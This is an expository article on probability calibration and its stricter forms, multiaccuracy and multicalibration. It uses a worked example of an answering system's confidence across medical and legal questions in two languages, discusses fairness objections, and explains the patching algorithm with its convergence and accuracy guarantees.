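# Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability as standards stronger than average calibration

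## Average calibration and the errors it hides

A probability forecaster is calibrated if the events it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Meteorologists have long judged rain forecasts this way, and machine-learning researchers now apply the same standard to medical risk scores and language models. But calibration is averaged over all the forecaster's cases, so a calibrated forecaster can still be badly wrong on large, easily recognised groups of them. Computer scientists have proposed two stricter standards to catch such errors. *Multicalibration*, from 2018, requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups of cases. *Outcome indistinguishability*, from 2020, requires that no test from a given class can distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random using the forecaster's probabilities.

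### Predictors, calibration and two scores

A *predictor* is a rule f that takes a case x and returns f(x), the probability it assigns to an *outcome* y being 1 rather than 0. For example, y might be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. An *answerer* is an AI system that answers questions and states a probability for each answer. For an answerer, a case is a question together with the system's answer, and y is 1 if the answer is right.

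The *base rate* of a population is the fraction of its cases whose outcome is 1. A *level set* is the collection of all cases to which the predictor gives the same probability v. Average calibration demands that the base rate inside each level set equal the number the predictor states there:

P(y = 1 | f(x) = v) = v, for every v that f uses.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the field by Gopalan and Hu (2025), adopts this definition of perfect calibration. The statistician Philip Dawid explained it using weather forecasts in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). For each forecast value, such as 30%, he takes all the days with a forecast close to that value, finds the proportion on which it rained, and plots that proportion against the forecast. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, and those of experienced weather forecasters come fairly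 close to it.

Few predictors hit the diagonal exactly, so one needs a measure of the miss. The usual choice is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, credit to a 1997 paper by Foster and Vohra:

ECE = Σ_v P(f(x) = v) · | P(y = 1 | f(x) = v) − v |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between the observed frequency and the predicted probability across level sets, weighted by each set's share of cases. Suppose a predictor assigns 80% to half of its cases and 30% to the other half. If the outcome occurs in 70% of the first half and 30% of the second, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

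The *Brier score* compares forecasts with outcomes one case at a time, without sorting them into level sets. Over n cases it is

Brier score = (1/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)²

and lower is better. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it at the US Weather Bureau. The original version adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so its values are twice those of the formula above. Brier's illustration was a run of ten forecasts over a period with rain on three occasions out of ten. They scored 0.19 on the original scale. A forecaster with no ability to tell one occasion from another does best by saying 30% every time, which scores 0.42.

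### A thousand questions

Suppose an answerer answers 1,000 questions, 250 for each combination of subject (medicine or law) and language (English or Spanish). The table shows how many it gets right.

| | English | Spanish | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 250 of 250 (100%) | 200 of 250 (80%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| Law | 100 of 250 (40%) | 150 of 250 (60%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Both subjects | 350 of 500 (70%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |

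The answerer states 70% every time, so its only level set contains all 1,000 questions. Exactly 70% of its answers are right, so its ECE is zero. But its stated confidence is 20 points too low on medicine and 20 points too high on law.

A stated 70% amounts to a prediction of 175 right answers in each cell. The actual counts differ from that by +75 for medicine in English, +25 for medicine in Spanish, −75 for law in English and −25 for law in Spanish, which add up to zero. ECE drops the sign of the error only after adding up everything inside a level set, so the surplus on medicine cancels the shortfall on law. Dropping the signs cell by cell would have given an average gap of 20 points.

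So the errors cancel only because the two subjects share a level set, and a trivial change can separate them. If the answerer gives 70.1% confidence on medicine and 69.9% on law, no user would notice the difference, but the answers now fall into two level sets, one right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the ECE jumps from zero to 19.9 points. Gopalan and Hu give a simpler example with two cases, one whose outcome is always 0 and one whose outcome is always 1. A predictor that assigns 1/2 to both has an ECE of zero, but moving the two forecasts slightly apart raises the ECE to almost 1/2. The common remedy is to sort forecasts into bins and treat each bin as one level set, but then the result depends on where the bins fall. A bin from 65% to 75% contains both subjects and gives an error of zero, while a bin edge at 70% separates them and gives an error of 19.9 points.

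Average calibration is still useful to people who have only the forecast to act on. Gopalan and Hu give the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by going without one on a wet day. If this person knew the true chance of rain, the best policy would be to carry the umbrella whenever that chance was at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, applying the same rule to it is still the best policy that depends on the forecast alone. That restriction matters. A user who relies on an answer only if it is at least 60% likely to be right will, given a forecast of 70% each time, rely on all 1,000 answers, including 500 legal answers of which half are wrong. A user who requires 80% will reject all of them, including 500 medical answers of which 90% are right. Both users can see which questions are medical, but the forecast doesn't help them use that information.

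### Calibrated and uninformative

Average calibration is a weak enough standard that the constant answer meets it, and so do much better forecasts. The four answerers below give the same answers to the same 1,000 questions and differ only in the probabilities they state.

| Stated probability | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on everything | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on medicine, 50% on law | 0 | 0.17 |
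| The true rate of each cell (100%, 80%, 40%, 60%) | 0 | 0.16 |
| 100% on every right answer, 0% on every wrong one | 0 | 0 |

All four predictors are perfectly calibrated. For the same medical question in Spanish, they give probabilities of 70%, 90%, 80%, and either 100% or 0%. These numbers don't contradict each other, because each describes a different level set. The definition of calibration gives no reason to prefer the last row to the first.

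The Brier score does prefer it, and a little algebra shows why. Write r(v) for the base rate in the level set where the predictor says v. Then

Brier score = average of (v − r(v))² + average of r(v)·(1 − r(v))

where both averages run over all cases. The first term measures miscalibration and is zero in every row of the table. The second shrinks as the level sets become purer, that is, as the predictor gets better at separating the cases that turn out 1 from those that turn out 0. Forecasters call this quality *sharpness* or *refinement*. Brier had already noticed in 1950 that good agreement between forecasts and frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, and that one also has to know how often they fall near 0% or 100%. Extreme forecasts are only worth something if they hold up, of course: in a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, the ones at 80% or above came before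 rain only half the time.

It is tempting to conclude that one should forget calibration and just look at the Brier score. The trouble is that a single score is hard to read. Let p*(x) stand for the true probability that case x has outcome 1, supposing there is such a thing. The expected Brier score then splits in a second way:

expected Brier score = average of (f(x) − p*(x))² + average of p*(x)·(1 − p*(x))

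The first part is the predictor's error and the second is the randomness of the world, and Gopalan and Hu point out that we cannot tell from the data how large each part is. The constant answerer scores 0.21 on the thousand questions. A flawless forecaster would expect the same score on questions where every answer really had a 70% chance of being right. We can distinguish the two situations only by comparing the score with that of a better predictor. The forecaster who knows the four cell rates scores 0.16, and the difference of 0.05 equals the average squared gap between 70% and those rates. For the same reason, the Brier score is no substitute for a calibration measure, because, as Hartline and colleagues note, it need not approach zero for a calibrated predictor however much data one collects.

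### The missing true probability

Although p* is the target, we can't directly require f(x) = p*(x) for each case, because nobody ever observes p*(x). We see only one outcome per case. Tomorrow it will either rain or not, and an answer the system has produced is either right or wrong.

More data of the same kind would not reveal the true probabilities. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked a random set of days before the start of time, and it is certain to rain on those days and stay dry on the rest. Both worlds produce the same kind of rainfall record, so no one can tell from the record which world is real.

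We can measure a frequency only over a set of cases, and each case belongs to many sets. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) considers the risk that a man named Sam will die within twelve months. An insurer can look up the death rate among people who match Sam in age, sex, smoking and exercise, but the rate depends on which characteristics are matched, and matching more of them shrinks the group until only Sam is left. The same problem arises with the thousand questions. A medical question in Spanish belongs to the set of all questions, of which 70% are answered correctly, but also to the medical questions (90%), the Spanish questions (70%) and the Spanish medical questions (80%). Narrowing the set further, for example to Spanish questions about heart drugs for children, would soon leave only one question.

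Researchers disagree about whether a single case has a true probability at all. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, which introduced the standard of that name, put "probabilities" in quotation marks when referring to the numbers that algorithms assign to individuals. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) treats the probability that one particular atom will decay within the hour as a manner of speaking. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, describes every probability as the output of a method that selects some features of a situation and turns them into a number. When doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they had presumably looked up the rate for women with a certain gene mutation, but other doctors might have placed her in a different class.

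Calibration compares forecasts with outcomes, not with true probabilities, which is why Dawid could say in 1982 that a forecaster need not worry about the "true" probability of rain. In the same paper, he proved a theorem that explains why this comparison is fair. The theorem applies to any test set of days, provided that the decision to include each day is made before its weather is known. A forecaster who believes the stated probabilities, and whose beliefs obey the laws of probability, must be certain that over a long enough run the average forecast on that set will match the frequency of rain on it. A mismatch therefore contradicts something the forecaster was certain of. The days must be chosen beforehand because otherwise someone could select only dry days, making the frequency of rain zero whatever the forecasts were.

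A check on a large set can therefore show that a forecast is wrong, but no check can show that it is right. Roth and colleagues use this to settle disputes. If two forecasters differ substantially on many cases, their average forecasts also differ on some large set of those cases, and counting the outcomes there shows that at least one of them is wrong. Suppose one forecaster says 70% on every question and another says 90% on medicine and 50% on law. The outcome is yes on 450 of the 500 medicine questions, so the first forecaster is wrong about medicine.

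Whether the errors show up then depends on which sets of questions one checks. Dividing the thousand questions by language shows no error in the constant answer, because it is right 70% of the time in both English and Spanish. Writers on algorithmic fairness often say that a score with this property "means the same thing" for members of both groups. The philosopher Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that people belong to many groups at once, and that calibration in the groups someone happened to check does not determine what a score means for a person who also belongs to others. Her objection seems right, since dividing the same questions by subject shows errors of 20 points in each direction.

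Requiring calibration on every set doesn't work either. As Hu observes, any imperfect predictor fails on the set of exactly the cases it gets wrong, so only a perfect predictor could pass. Dawid's 2014 survey considers a more reasonable requirement, calibration on every set that can be picked out using the information the forecaster had, such as the Tuesdays that follow two wet days. A forecaster who always says 50% in a place where it rains every other day would fail this test. Any two forecasters who use the same information and both pass must agree more and more closely over time. But this agreement holds only in the limit and doesn't determine the forecast for any particular day, and no forecasting procedure can guarantee a pass whatever the weather does.

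That leaves a choice of sets between one and all of them, and Höltgen bases the choice on how people use the forecasts. On this account, forecasts are useful because their sum over a set predicts how many of its events will happen, and the sets that matter are those whose events have the same value to the user. A person who minds rain equally every day needs calibration only within each group of days with the same forecast. If umbrellas fail in high wind, that person needs calibration on windy and calm days separately. A clinic that sends the answerer only medical questions would expect 350 right answers out of 500 and get 450, so the zero ECE over all 1,000 questions would not help it.

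## Calibration within groups, multiaccuracy and multicalibration

The clinic could protect itself by checking calibration on the medical questions alone. To write such a check down, let a *group* be a rule g that reads a case and returns g(x) = 1 if the case belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't. "Medical questions" is a group, and so is "questions in Spanish". A predictor is calibrated within a group if

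P(y = 1 | f(x) = v, g(x) = 1) = v, for every v that f uses in the group.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) includes calibration within groups among its conditions for a fair risk score, such as a score for how likely a defendant is to be arrested again.

If the groups don't overlap, calibration within groups is ordinary calibration done several times. One can fit separate predictors to the medical and legal questions, and adjusting one doesn't change the other. On the thousand questions, the combined predictor, called the *subject predictor* here, might assign 90% to each medical question and 50% to each legal one.

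Calibrating a predictor within each group is harder when the groups overlap. A medical question in Spanish belongs to both "medicine" and "Spanish", but the predictor gives only one number for it, so a change that improves calibration in one group can worsen it in the other. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) notes that one therefore cannot patch overlapping groups independently.

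### Multiaccuracy, with and without calibration

The mildest standard for a family of overlapping groups is *multiaccuracy*. In every group, the average forecast must match the base rate to within a tolerance α:

|E[g(x)·(y − f(x))]| ≤ α, for every group g in the family.

E is an average over all cases, but only group members contribute to it because g(x) is 0 outside the group. For the answerer that assigns 70% confidence to every answer, accuracy on medical questions is 20 points higher than its confidence. Medical questions are half of all cases, so its error on that group is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, ten times a tolerance of 0.01. Its error on the English questions is zero.

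Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced multiaccuracy in *Multicalibration* (2018), along with the stricter standard of multicalibration. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues point out in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) that complexity theorists had already used a condition equivalent to multiaccuracy in 2009.

Multiaccuracy compares only averages, so forecasts can satisfy it and still be badly wrong. Suppose an answerer is right on 90% of medicine questions and 50% of law questions, but forecasts 40% for medicine and 100% for law. Its average forecast is 70% in both English and Spanish, which matches the base rate in each language. If the languages are the only groups, its multiaccuracy error is zero.

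One could at least correct that answerer's forecasts by inverting them. Casacuberta and colleagues construct a case where no such correction works. Some simple rule in the family predicts the outcome correctly three times out of four, and the predictor is perfectly multiaccurate for the family. But at every forecast value, exactly half of the outcomes are 1, so no reinterpretation of the forecasts beats a coin toss.

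Adding average calibration to multiaccuracy fixes this. The combined standard is *calibrated multiaccuracy*, and Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, define its error as the larger of the multiaccuracy error and the ECE. The backwards answerer fails this standard because its ECE is 50 points.

Calibration and multiaccuracy together give a stronger guarantee than either suggests alone. When a calibrated predictor forecasts 90%, the outcome occurs nine times in ten, so the forecast is informative. A calibrated predictor is useless only if its forecasts always stay close to 50%. Multiaccuracy rules that out whenever some rule in the family predicts the outcome, because the forecasts must then be correlated with that rule about as strongly as the outcomes are. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that guessing "yes" whenever the forecast is above 50% does at least as well as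 the best rule in the family, apart from a loss that shrinks with the tolerance. They call calibrated multiaccuracy the "Goldilocks zone" because it gives much of what multicalibration gives with less computation.

### Multicalibration

A predictor can satisfy calibrated multiaccuracy and still be miscalibrated within a group. The subject predictor is calibrated over all thousand questions, and its average forecast is correct in medicine, law, English and Spanish, but it is miscalibrated within each language.

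| | When it says 90% (medicine) | When it says 50% (law) | Average forecast | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% right | 40% right | 70% | 70% |
| Spanish | 80% right | 60% right | 70% | 70% |

*Multicalibration* requires calibration within every group of the family, at each value the predictor states:

Σ_v |E[g(x)·1{f(x) = v}·(y − v)]| ≤ α, for every group g in the family.

The factor 1{f(x) = v} is 1 when the predictor outputs v and 0 otherwise, so each term of the sum covers the members of one group inside one level set. For the subject predictor and the English questions, each of the two terms is 0.25 × 0.10, and the error is 0.05. The multicalibration error differs from the multiaccuracy error only in taking the absolute value of each term before adding. The multiaccuracy error can never be larger, because it keeps the signs and terms with opposite signs cancel, as the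 two terms do in this example.

The next table compares four answerers. Each family also includes the group of all questions, so multicalibration implies average calibration.

| Stated probability | ECE | Multiaccuracy error, languages | Multicalibration error, languages | Multicalibration error, languages and subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 40% on medicine, 100% on law | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
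| 90% on medicine, 50% on law | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The true rate of each cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows how overlapping groups can constrain a predictor. Suppose a predictor sees only the subject and language of a question and has no calibration error on any of the four groups. It can't give the same value to medical and legal questions, because medical answers are right at least 80% of the time and legal ones at most 60%, so no single value would be calibrated in both subjects. Within one subject, it can't give the same value to both languages either, since their rates differ too. It therefore has to predict the true rate for each combination of subject and language, even though combinations such as "legal questions in Spanish" aren't among the four groups. In general, however, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) points out that a multicalibrated predictor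 can still give the same value to many cases with different probabilities.

There are also standards in between. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, multiply each error by a weight w that depends on the forecast, and require |E[g(x)·w(f(x))·(y − f(x))]| ≤ α. With w = 1 this is multiaccuracy. If w can pick out any narrow interval of forecasts, it is close to full multicalibration. Between the two, they let w be a power of the forecast, and just adding w = f(x) already rules out overconfidence inside a group. To see why, take zero tolerance and write p*(x) for the true probability, as before. The added condition makes E[g·f·p*] equal to E[g·f²], and therefore

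0 ≤ E[g·(f − p*)²] = E[g·p*²] − E[g·f²].

Since the averages of f and p* also agree in the group, the forecasts there can't be more spread out than the true probabilities. The subject predictor must therefore fail in Spanish, where its forecasts lie 20 points either side of 70% but the true rates lie only 10 points either side. The weighted errors partly cancel, leaving 0.01, so the predictor would just pass with a tolerance of 0.01.

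### Groups that a simple rule can find

The strength of multicalibration depends on the family of groups it covers. Hebert-Johnson and colleagues treated the choice of family as a question of fairness. The 2017 preprint of their paper, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, distinguishes two ways an algorithm can come to discriminate. The training data may already be biased towards some people, or the analysis may introduce a bias that the data don't support, by accident or on purpose. Multicalibration is meant to address the second.

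A typical case is what Gopalan and colleagues call *algorithmic stereotyping*, where everyone in a group gets a similar forecast despite real differences among them. For example, a bank might give each applicant from a poor district the district's average repayment rate as a forecast. The bank then turns away the district's reliable borrowers, even though its forecasts are calibrated within the district. Making the district a protected group doesn't help these borrowers, but a check on a smaller group made up mostly of them would.

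A check of every possible set of people would include that smaller group, but, as Lily Hu observed, only a perfect predictor could pass it. Allowing an error of up to α on each set barely loosens the requirement. The forecasts would still have to be within 2α of the true probabilities on average, because the cases where they are too low could contribute an error of at most α, and so could the cases where they are too high.

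Hebert-Johnson and colleagues require calibration only on groups that are *computationally identifiable*, meaning that some rule from a chosen class can pick out their members from the available features. The class might be all small decision trees, or all rules that specify the values of three features. With twenty yes/no features, there are 9,120 such three-feature rules, and each person belongs to 1,140 of the groups they define. The bank's forecasts must be calibrated on the reliable borrowers if a rule in the class can pick them out, but need not be if only a more complicated rule could.

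The requirement therefore becomes stricter as the family of groups grows. With a single group containing everything, it is average calibration. When each case is a group of its own, the error on a group is the case's share of the population times the gap between f(x) and p*(x), so a predictor has zero error only if it outputs the true probabilities. Useful families lie between these extremes, and the procedure that corrects a predictor searches the family for a group on which the predictor still fails.

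### What the tolerance allows in rare groups

The averages in these definitions run over all cases, so if a group makes up a share μ of the cases, its multicalibration error is μ times the ECE inside the group. A tolerance of α therefore allows an ECE of up to α/μ inside the group, and this limit is looser for smaller groups.

With α = 0.01, the answerer's confidence may be off by 2 points on medical questions, which make up half of the total, but by 50 points in a group that makes up 2% of cases. For example, if 20 of the thousand questions are Spanish questions about heart drugs for children, the answerer might assign 70% confidence to each but get only 4 right instead of the expected 14. The weighted error is 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01, so the answerer passes. A group with a share of 1% or less passes whatever the answerer's confidence, because no forecast can be off by more than 100 points. Any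 predictor therefore passes at this tolerance when each of the thousand questions is its own group, with a share of 0.1%.

Other versions of the definition rescale a group's error. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports MaxECE, the largest ECE within any group. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) divide each group's error by its noise level, the error that chance alone would tend to produce in a group of that size. Small groups then count roughly in proportion to the square root of their size. The table shows the largest error each version allows in a group if the tolerance allows 1 point of error over the whole population.

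| Version | 50% of cases | 10% of cases | 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by the group's share | 2 points | 10 points | 50 points |
| Divided by the noise level | 1.4 points | 3.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Computed inside the group | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |

The middle row is approximate. It assumes a similar mix of forecasts in every group, and Guy and colleagues don't use the ECE. They sort cases by forecast and look for the range with the largest total error, which avoids the ECE's arbitrary bins. *Fair Risk Control* (2024), which deals with forecasts of quantiles rather than probabilities, limits the average squared error inside a group to α divided by the group's share. Taking the square root gives the same pattern as the middle row.

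The standard in the bottom row can't be checked on a small group, although it looks like the fairest. If each of 20 answers has a 70% chance of being right, the fraction that is right has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point takes about 2,100 questions. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) raises this problem as an objection to multicalibration in general, since corrections based on a handful of observations can overfit. The 2018 paper dealt with it by measuring error within each group, ignoring a small fraction of the group's members, and giving its guarantee only for groups above a minimum share of the population. Guy and colleagues suggest leaving out groups with fewer than about ten members.

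So no version protects a group that is too small to measure. The share-weighted version is the most convenient for theory, but a predictor can satisfy it despite large errors on such a group, without any warning. Anyone relying on it should first work out α/μ for the smallest group they care about.

The versions also differ in how they combine errors across level sets. One can add up the absolute errors, as above, average the squared errors, as *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* does, or limit only the largest error. Limiting only the largest error can allow a much larger total. For example, a predictor that uses 100 values and has an error of 0.001 at each would satisfy a limit of 0.001, but its errors add up to 0.1. Another version, *strict* multicalibration, takes the worst group separately at each stated value before averaging. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness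 and Back* (2023) proves that it implies ordinary multicalibration.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) instead compares two groups by subtracting one group's base rate from the other's among cases with the same score. For the subject predictor, the English base rate minus the Spanish base rate is +20 points at a stated 90% and −20 points at a stated 50%. Each difference is informative, but the paper's overall measure is a weighted sum of them, which is zero here. The measure therefore allows the cancellation that multicalibration was designed to prevent.

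### Objections from fairness

Someone has to choose the groups, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) objects to choosing them by computational convenience. It would consider only groups whose membership is a likely cause of an unjust inequality. The usual reply is that the choice matters less when the family of groups is rich enough. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) found in *Multiaccuracy* that their correction method could improve accuracy for groups such as black women even when the algorithm wasn't given race or gender. Guy and colleagues generate groups automatically by repeatedly picking a feature at random and keeping the cases on one side of its median. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses in production and that needs no list of protected groups.

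This answers only part of the objection. Automatic search removes the need to name groups in advance, but someone still has to decide which features to record and how complicated the rules defining groups can be. If nothing in the data reflects the disadvantage, no search will find it. A short list of important groups is still useful alongside a large family, because those are the groups worth collecting enough cases to measure.

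A more serious problem is that the outcomes themselves may be biased. Many American health systems use algorithms to select patients for extra care. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) cites one such algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, as a reason to want multicalibration, because its calibration errors differed by race, which could give patients different access to care. But the algorithm's main fault was that it predicted future health costs and treated them as a measure of health needs. Black patients tend to have lower costs because they are less likely to seek or receive care, so the algorithm rated them as less ill than they were. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls this *label bias*. According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, Obermeyer and colleagues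 found that correcting the fault would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered one algorithm at one medical centre.

Multicalibration would not have caught this, because a predictor of costs can be perfectly calibrated in every racial group, and in every smaller group too, and help can still go to the wrong people. Hebert-Johnson and colleagues set out to deal with bias introduced by the analysis, not bias in the data, but the limitation also matters for an answerer. If graders mark fluent wrong answers as right, a multicalibrated answerer will predict the graders' marks, and its confidence in those answers will be too high in every group.

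The remaining conflict is mathematical, between calibration within groups and the common view that a fair score should make equally large errors in each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan express this view as *balance*, which requires the average forecast to be the same in both groups among cases whose outcome is 1, and likewise among cases whose outcome is 0. For a predictor that outputs only 0 or 1, balance means that both groups have the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate. They proved that a predictor can satisfy both calibration within groups and balance only if the groups have the same base rate or the predictor is perfect.

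The reason fits in a few lines. Let b be a group's base rate, s₁ the average forecast among its cases with outcome 1, and s₀ the average among those with outcome 0. In a calibrated group the overall average forecast is b, so

b·s₁ + (1 − b)·s₀ = b, which gives (1 − b)·s₀ = b·(1 − s₁).

If two groups share the same s₀ and s₁ but differ in b, the equation can hold for both only when s₀ = 0 and s₁ = 1, that is, when prediction is perfect. This follows from the average forecast in each group alone, so exact multiaccuracy is enough to rule out balance. On the thousand questions, even the answerer that states the true rate of each cell assigns an average confidence of 80% to its wrong medical answers and 48% to its wrong legal answers.

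Multicalibration doesn't remove the conflict, but it limits the range of the error rates. Gopalan and colleagues show that even their version with w = f(x) keeps s₁ between the group's base rate and the value that the true probabilities would give. For legal questions, this means between 50% and 52%, taking the cell rates as the true probabilities. Whether that is good enough depends on who is harmed by the errors. When the groups are question topics such as medicine and law, there is little reason to insist on equal error rates, and a user deciding whether to trust an answer needs calibration more. When the groups are defendants or patients, the people wrongly scored are harmed, so the case for equal error rates is much stronger.

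## How a predictor is corrected until it is multicalibrated

One can make any predictor multicalibrated by repeatedly finding a group and a predicted value where the forecast and the observed frequency disagree, and changing the forecast there. Each correction can make the forecasts worse for some other group, but the process provably ends, and the proof also shows that the corrections improve accuracy.

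### The patching algorithm

Hebert-Johnson and colleagues gave the algorithm in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. Leaving aside some details about sampling, it works as follows.

1. Take a group g and a value v, and collect the members of g whose current forecast is v.
2. Compute r, the fraction of these cases whose outcome is 1.
3. If r and v differ by more than the tolerance allows, change the forecast for these cases from v to r and leave all other forecasts alone.
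4. Go on to the next group and value. Stop when a full pass changes nothing.

Each change of forecast is called a *patch*. The table shows the patches for the thousand questions, starting from the constant 70% forecast and taking the groups in the order medicine, law, English, Spanish. An error of 10 percentage points counts as 0.10.

| Patch | Old forecast | New forecast | Share × error² | Brier score afterwards |
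|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.2100 |
| Medicine at 70% | 70% | 90% | 0.50 × 0.20² = 0.0200 | 0.1900 |
| Law at 70% | 70% | 50% | 0.50 × 0.20² = 0.0200 | 0.1700 |
| English at 90% | 90% | 100% | 0.25 × 0.10² = 0.0025 | 0.1675 |
| English at 50% | 50% | 40% | 0.25 × 0.10² = 0.0025 | 0.1650 |
| Spanish at 90% | 90% | 80% | 0.25 × 0.10² = 0.0025 | 0.1625 |
| Spanish at 50% | 50% | 60% | 0.25 × 0.10² = 0.0025 | 0.1600 |

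The third patch applies to exactly the medical questions in English, even though "medical questions in English" is not one of the four groups. This happens because only medical questions have a forecast of 90% after the first two patches.

The first two patches turn the constant forecast into the subject predictor, which creates the language errors that the other four patches repair. The algorithm could conceivably cycle forever if fixing subject errors kept creating language errors and vice versa.

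### Why it stops

The Brier score rules this out. Suppose a patch covers a share m of all cases and moves their forecast from v to r, and write b = r − v for the error it corrects. By the decomposition given earlier, the average squared error inside the patch is (v − r)² + r(1 − r) before the change and r(1 − r) after it. Nothing changes outside the patch, so the overall Brier score falls by exactly

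m·b².

The Brier score is always between 0 and 1, so if every patch lowers it by at least τ, there can be at most 1/τ patches. A predictor that starts with a score of 0.21 can be patched at most 0.21/τ times, which is 84 times for τ = 0.0025. The predictor in the example needs six patches.

The tolerance α determines τ. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* measures a group's error by summing m·b² over the stated values, and rounds all forecasts to a grid of about 1/α values. If a group's error exceeds α, patching at least one of those values must yield a gain of about α². Allowing for the effect of rounding, the algorithm needs fewer than 4/α² patches. This bound is loose, and catching the language errors in the example requires α just below 0.005, which makes it about 160,000 patches.

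The bound depends on neither the number of groups nor the complexity of the true probabilities. The finished predictor is the starting predictor plus a list of patches, so a short list makes it compact even when the family of groups is huge and the true probabilities follow no simple rule. To forecast a new legal question in Spanish, for example, one starts at 70%, applies the second patch to get 50%, and then applies the sixth to get 60%.

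### The effect on accuracy

Every patch lowers the Brier score, so multicalibrating a predictor doesn't reduce its accuracy by that measure, apart from a small loss due to rounding. Other fairness requirements, such as balance, can force a predictor to be less accurate.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* proves a stronger result for a new predictor that is also calibrated on each level set of the old one. The new predictor's average squared distance from the true probabilities is smaller than the old one's by at least the average squared change in the forecasts, minus a term proportional to the tolerance. So when multicalibration changes the forecasts a lot, it also makes them much more accurate. In the example, the forecasts move by 30, 10, 30 and 10 points in the four cells, so the average squared change is 0.05, which equals the fall in the Brier score.

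The same idea works with several predictors. Adding all their level sets to the family of groups produces a predictor whose average squared distance from the true probabilities is at most 6α greater than that of the best of them.

But this holds only for the average over all cases, and a patch can make the forecasts worse for some of the cases it covers. For example, the answerer gets only 4 of the 20 Spanish questions about heart drugs for children right, or 20%. The first patch raises their forecast from 70% to 90% along with the rest of medicine, so the error on them grows from 50 points to 70. Later patches may correct this, but only if the family contains groups that separate these questions from the rest.

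### Finding the next patch

Most of the computation goes into finding a group on which the predictor still fails. The simplest search checks every group in the family, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. If each group is defined by a rule that fixes the values of six out of twenty yes/no features, there are about 2.5 million groups to check.

The alternative is to treat the search as a learning problem. Each case with forecast v gets the label y − v, the amount by which the outcome y exceeds the forecast, and every other case gets the label 0. If a group fails at v, its labels don't average to zero, so the rule that defines the group correlates with the labels. Finding such a rule is known as *weak agnostic learning*. It is agnostic because the rules in the class needn't fit the labels well. It is weak because, if some rule in the class has a correlation of at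 least ρ with the labels (the average of rule times label), the learner need only return a rule with a correlation of at least ρ′, which may be smaller than ρ. The returned rule needn't belong to the class.

A rule from outside the class still improves the predictor. Suppose the learner returns a rule h with values between −1 and 1. Adding η·h(x) to each forecast in the level set lowers the Brier score by

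2η·E[h·(y − v)] − η²·E[h²] ≥ 2ηρ′ − η²,

where both averages count cases outside the level set as zero. Choosing η = ρ′ gives a gain of at least ρ′². The earlier argument then limits the number of such steps to 1/ρ′².

Conversely, a fast method for multicalibration would give a fast method for agnostic learning, which is notoriously hard for rich classes. By the result of Casacuberta and colleagues, guessing "yes" whenever a multicalibrated predictor gives a probability above 50% predicts the labels nearly as well as the best rule in the family. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* concludes that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case time to achieve multicalibration for some families must grow as some fixed power of the number of groups.

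In practice people use ordinary learning methods and accept that these may miss something. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (2023) connects the algorithm to *boosting*, a family of methods that build a strong predictor from many weak ones. Its version needs only a standard regression method, run on subsets of the original data. The paper also gives a condition under which the forecasts converge to the true probabilities. Roughly, the condition is that whenever a subset still contains something to learn, some rule in the class predicts slightly better there than a constant does.

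Multiaccuracy is easier to achieve than multicalibration because its groups don't depend on the forecasts. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* explains that a single linear regression is enough. The regression adds a constant to the forecast for each group a case belongs to, with the constants set to minimise the squared error. The remaining errors then average to zero in every group. On the thousand questions, starting from 70%, this gives the subject predictor.

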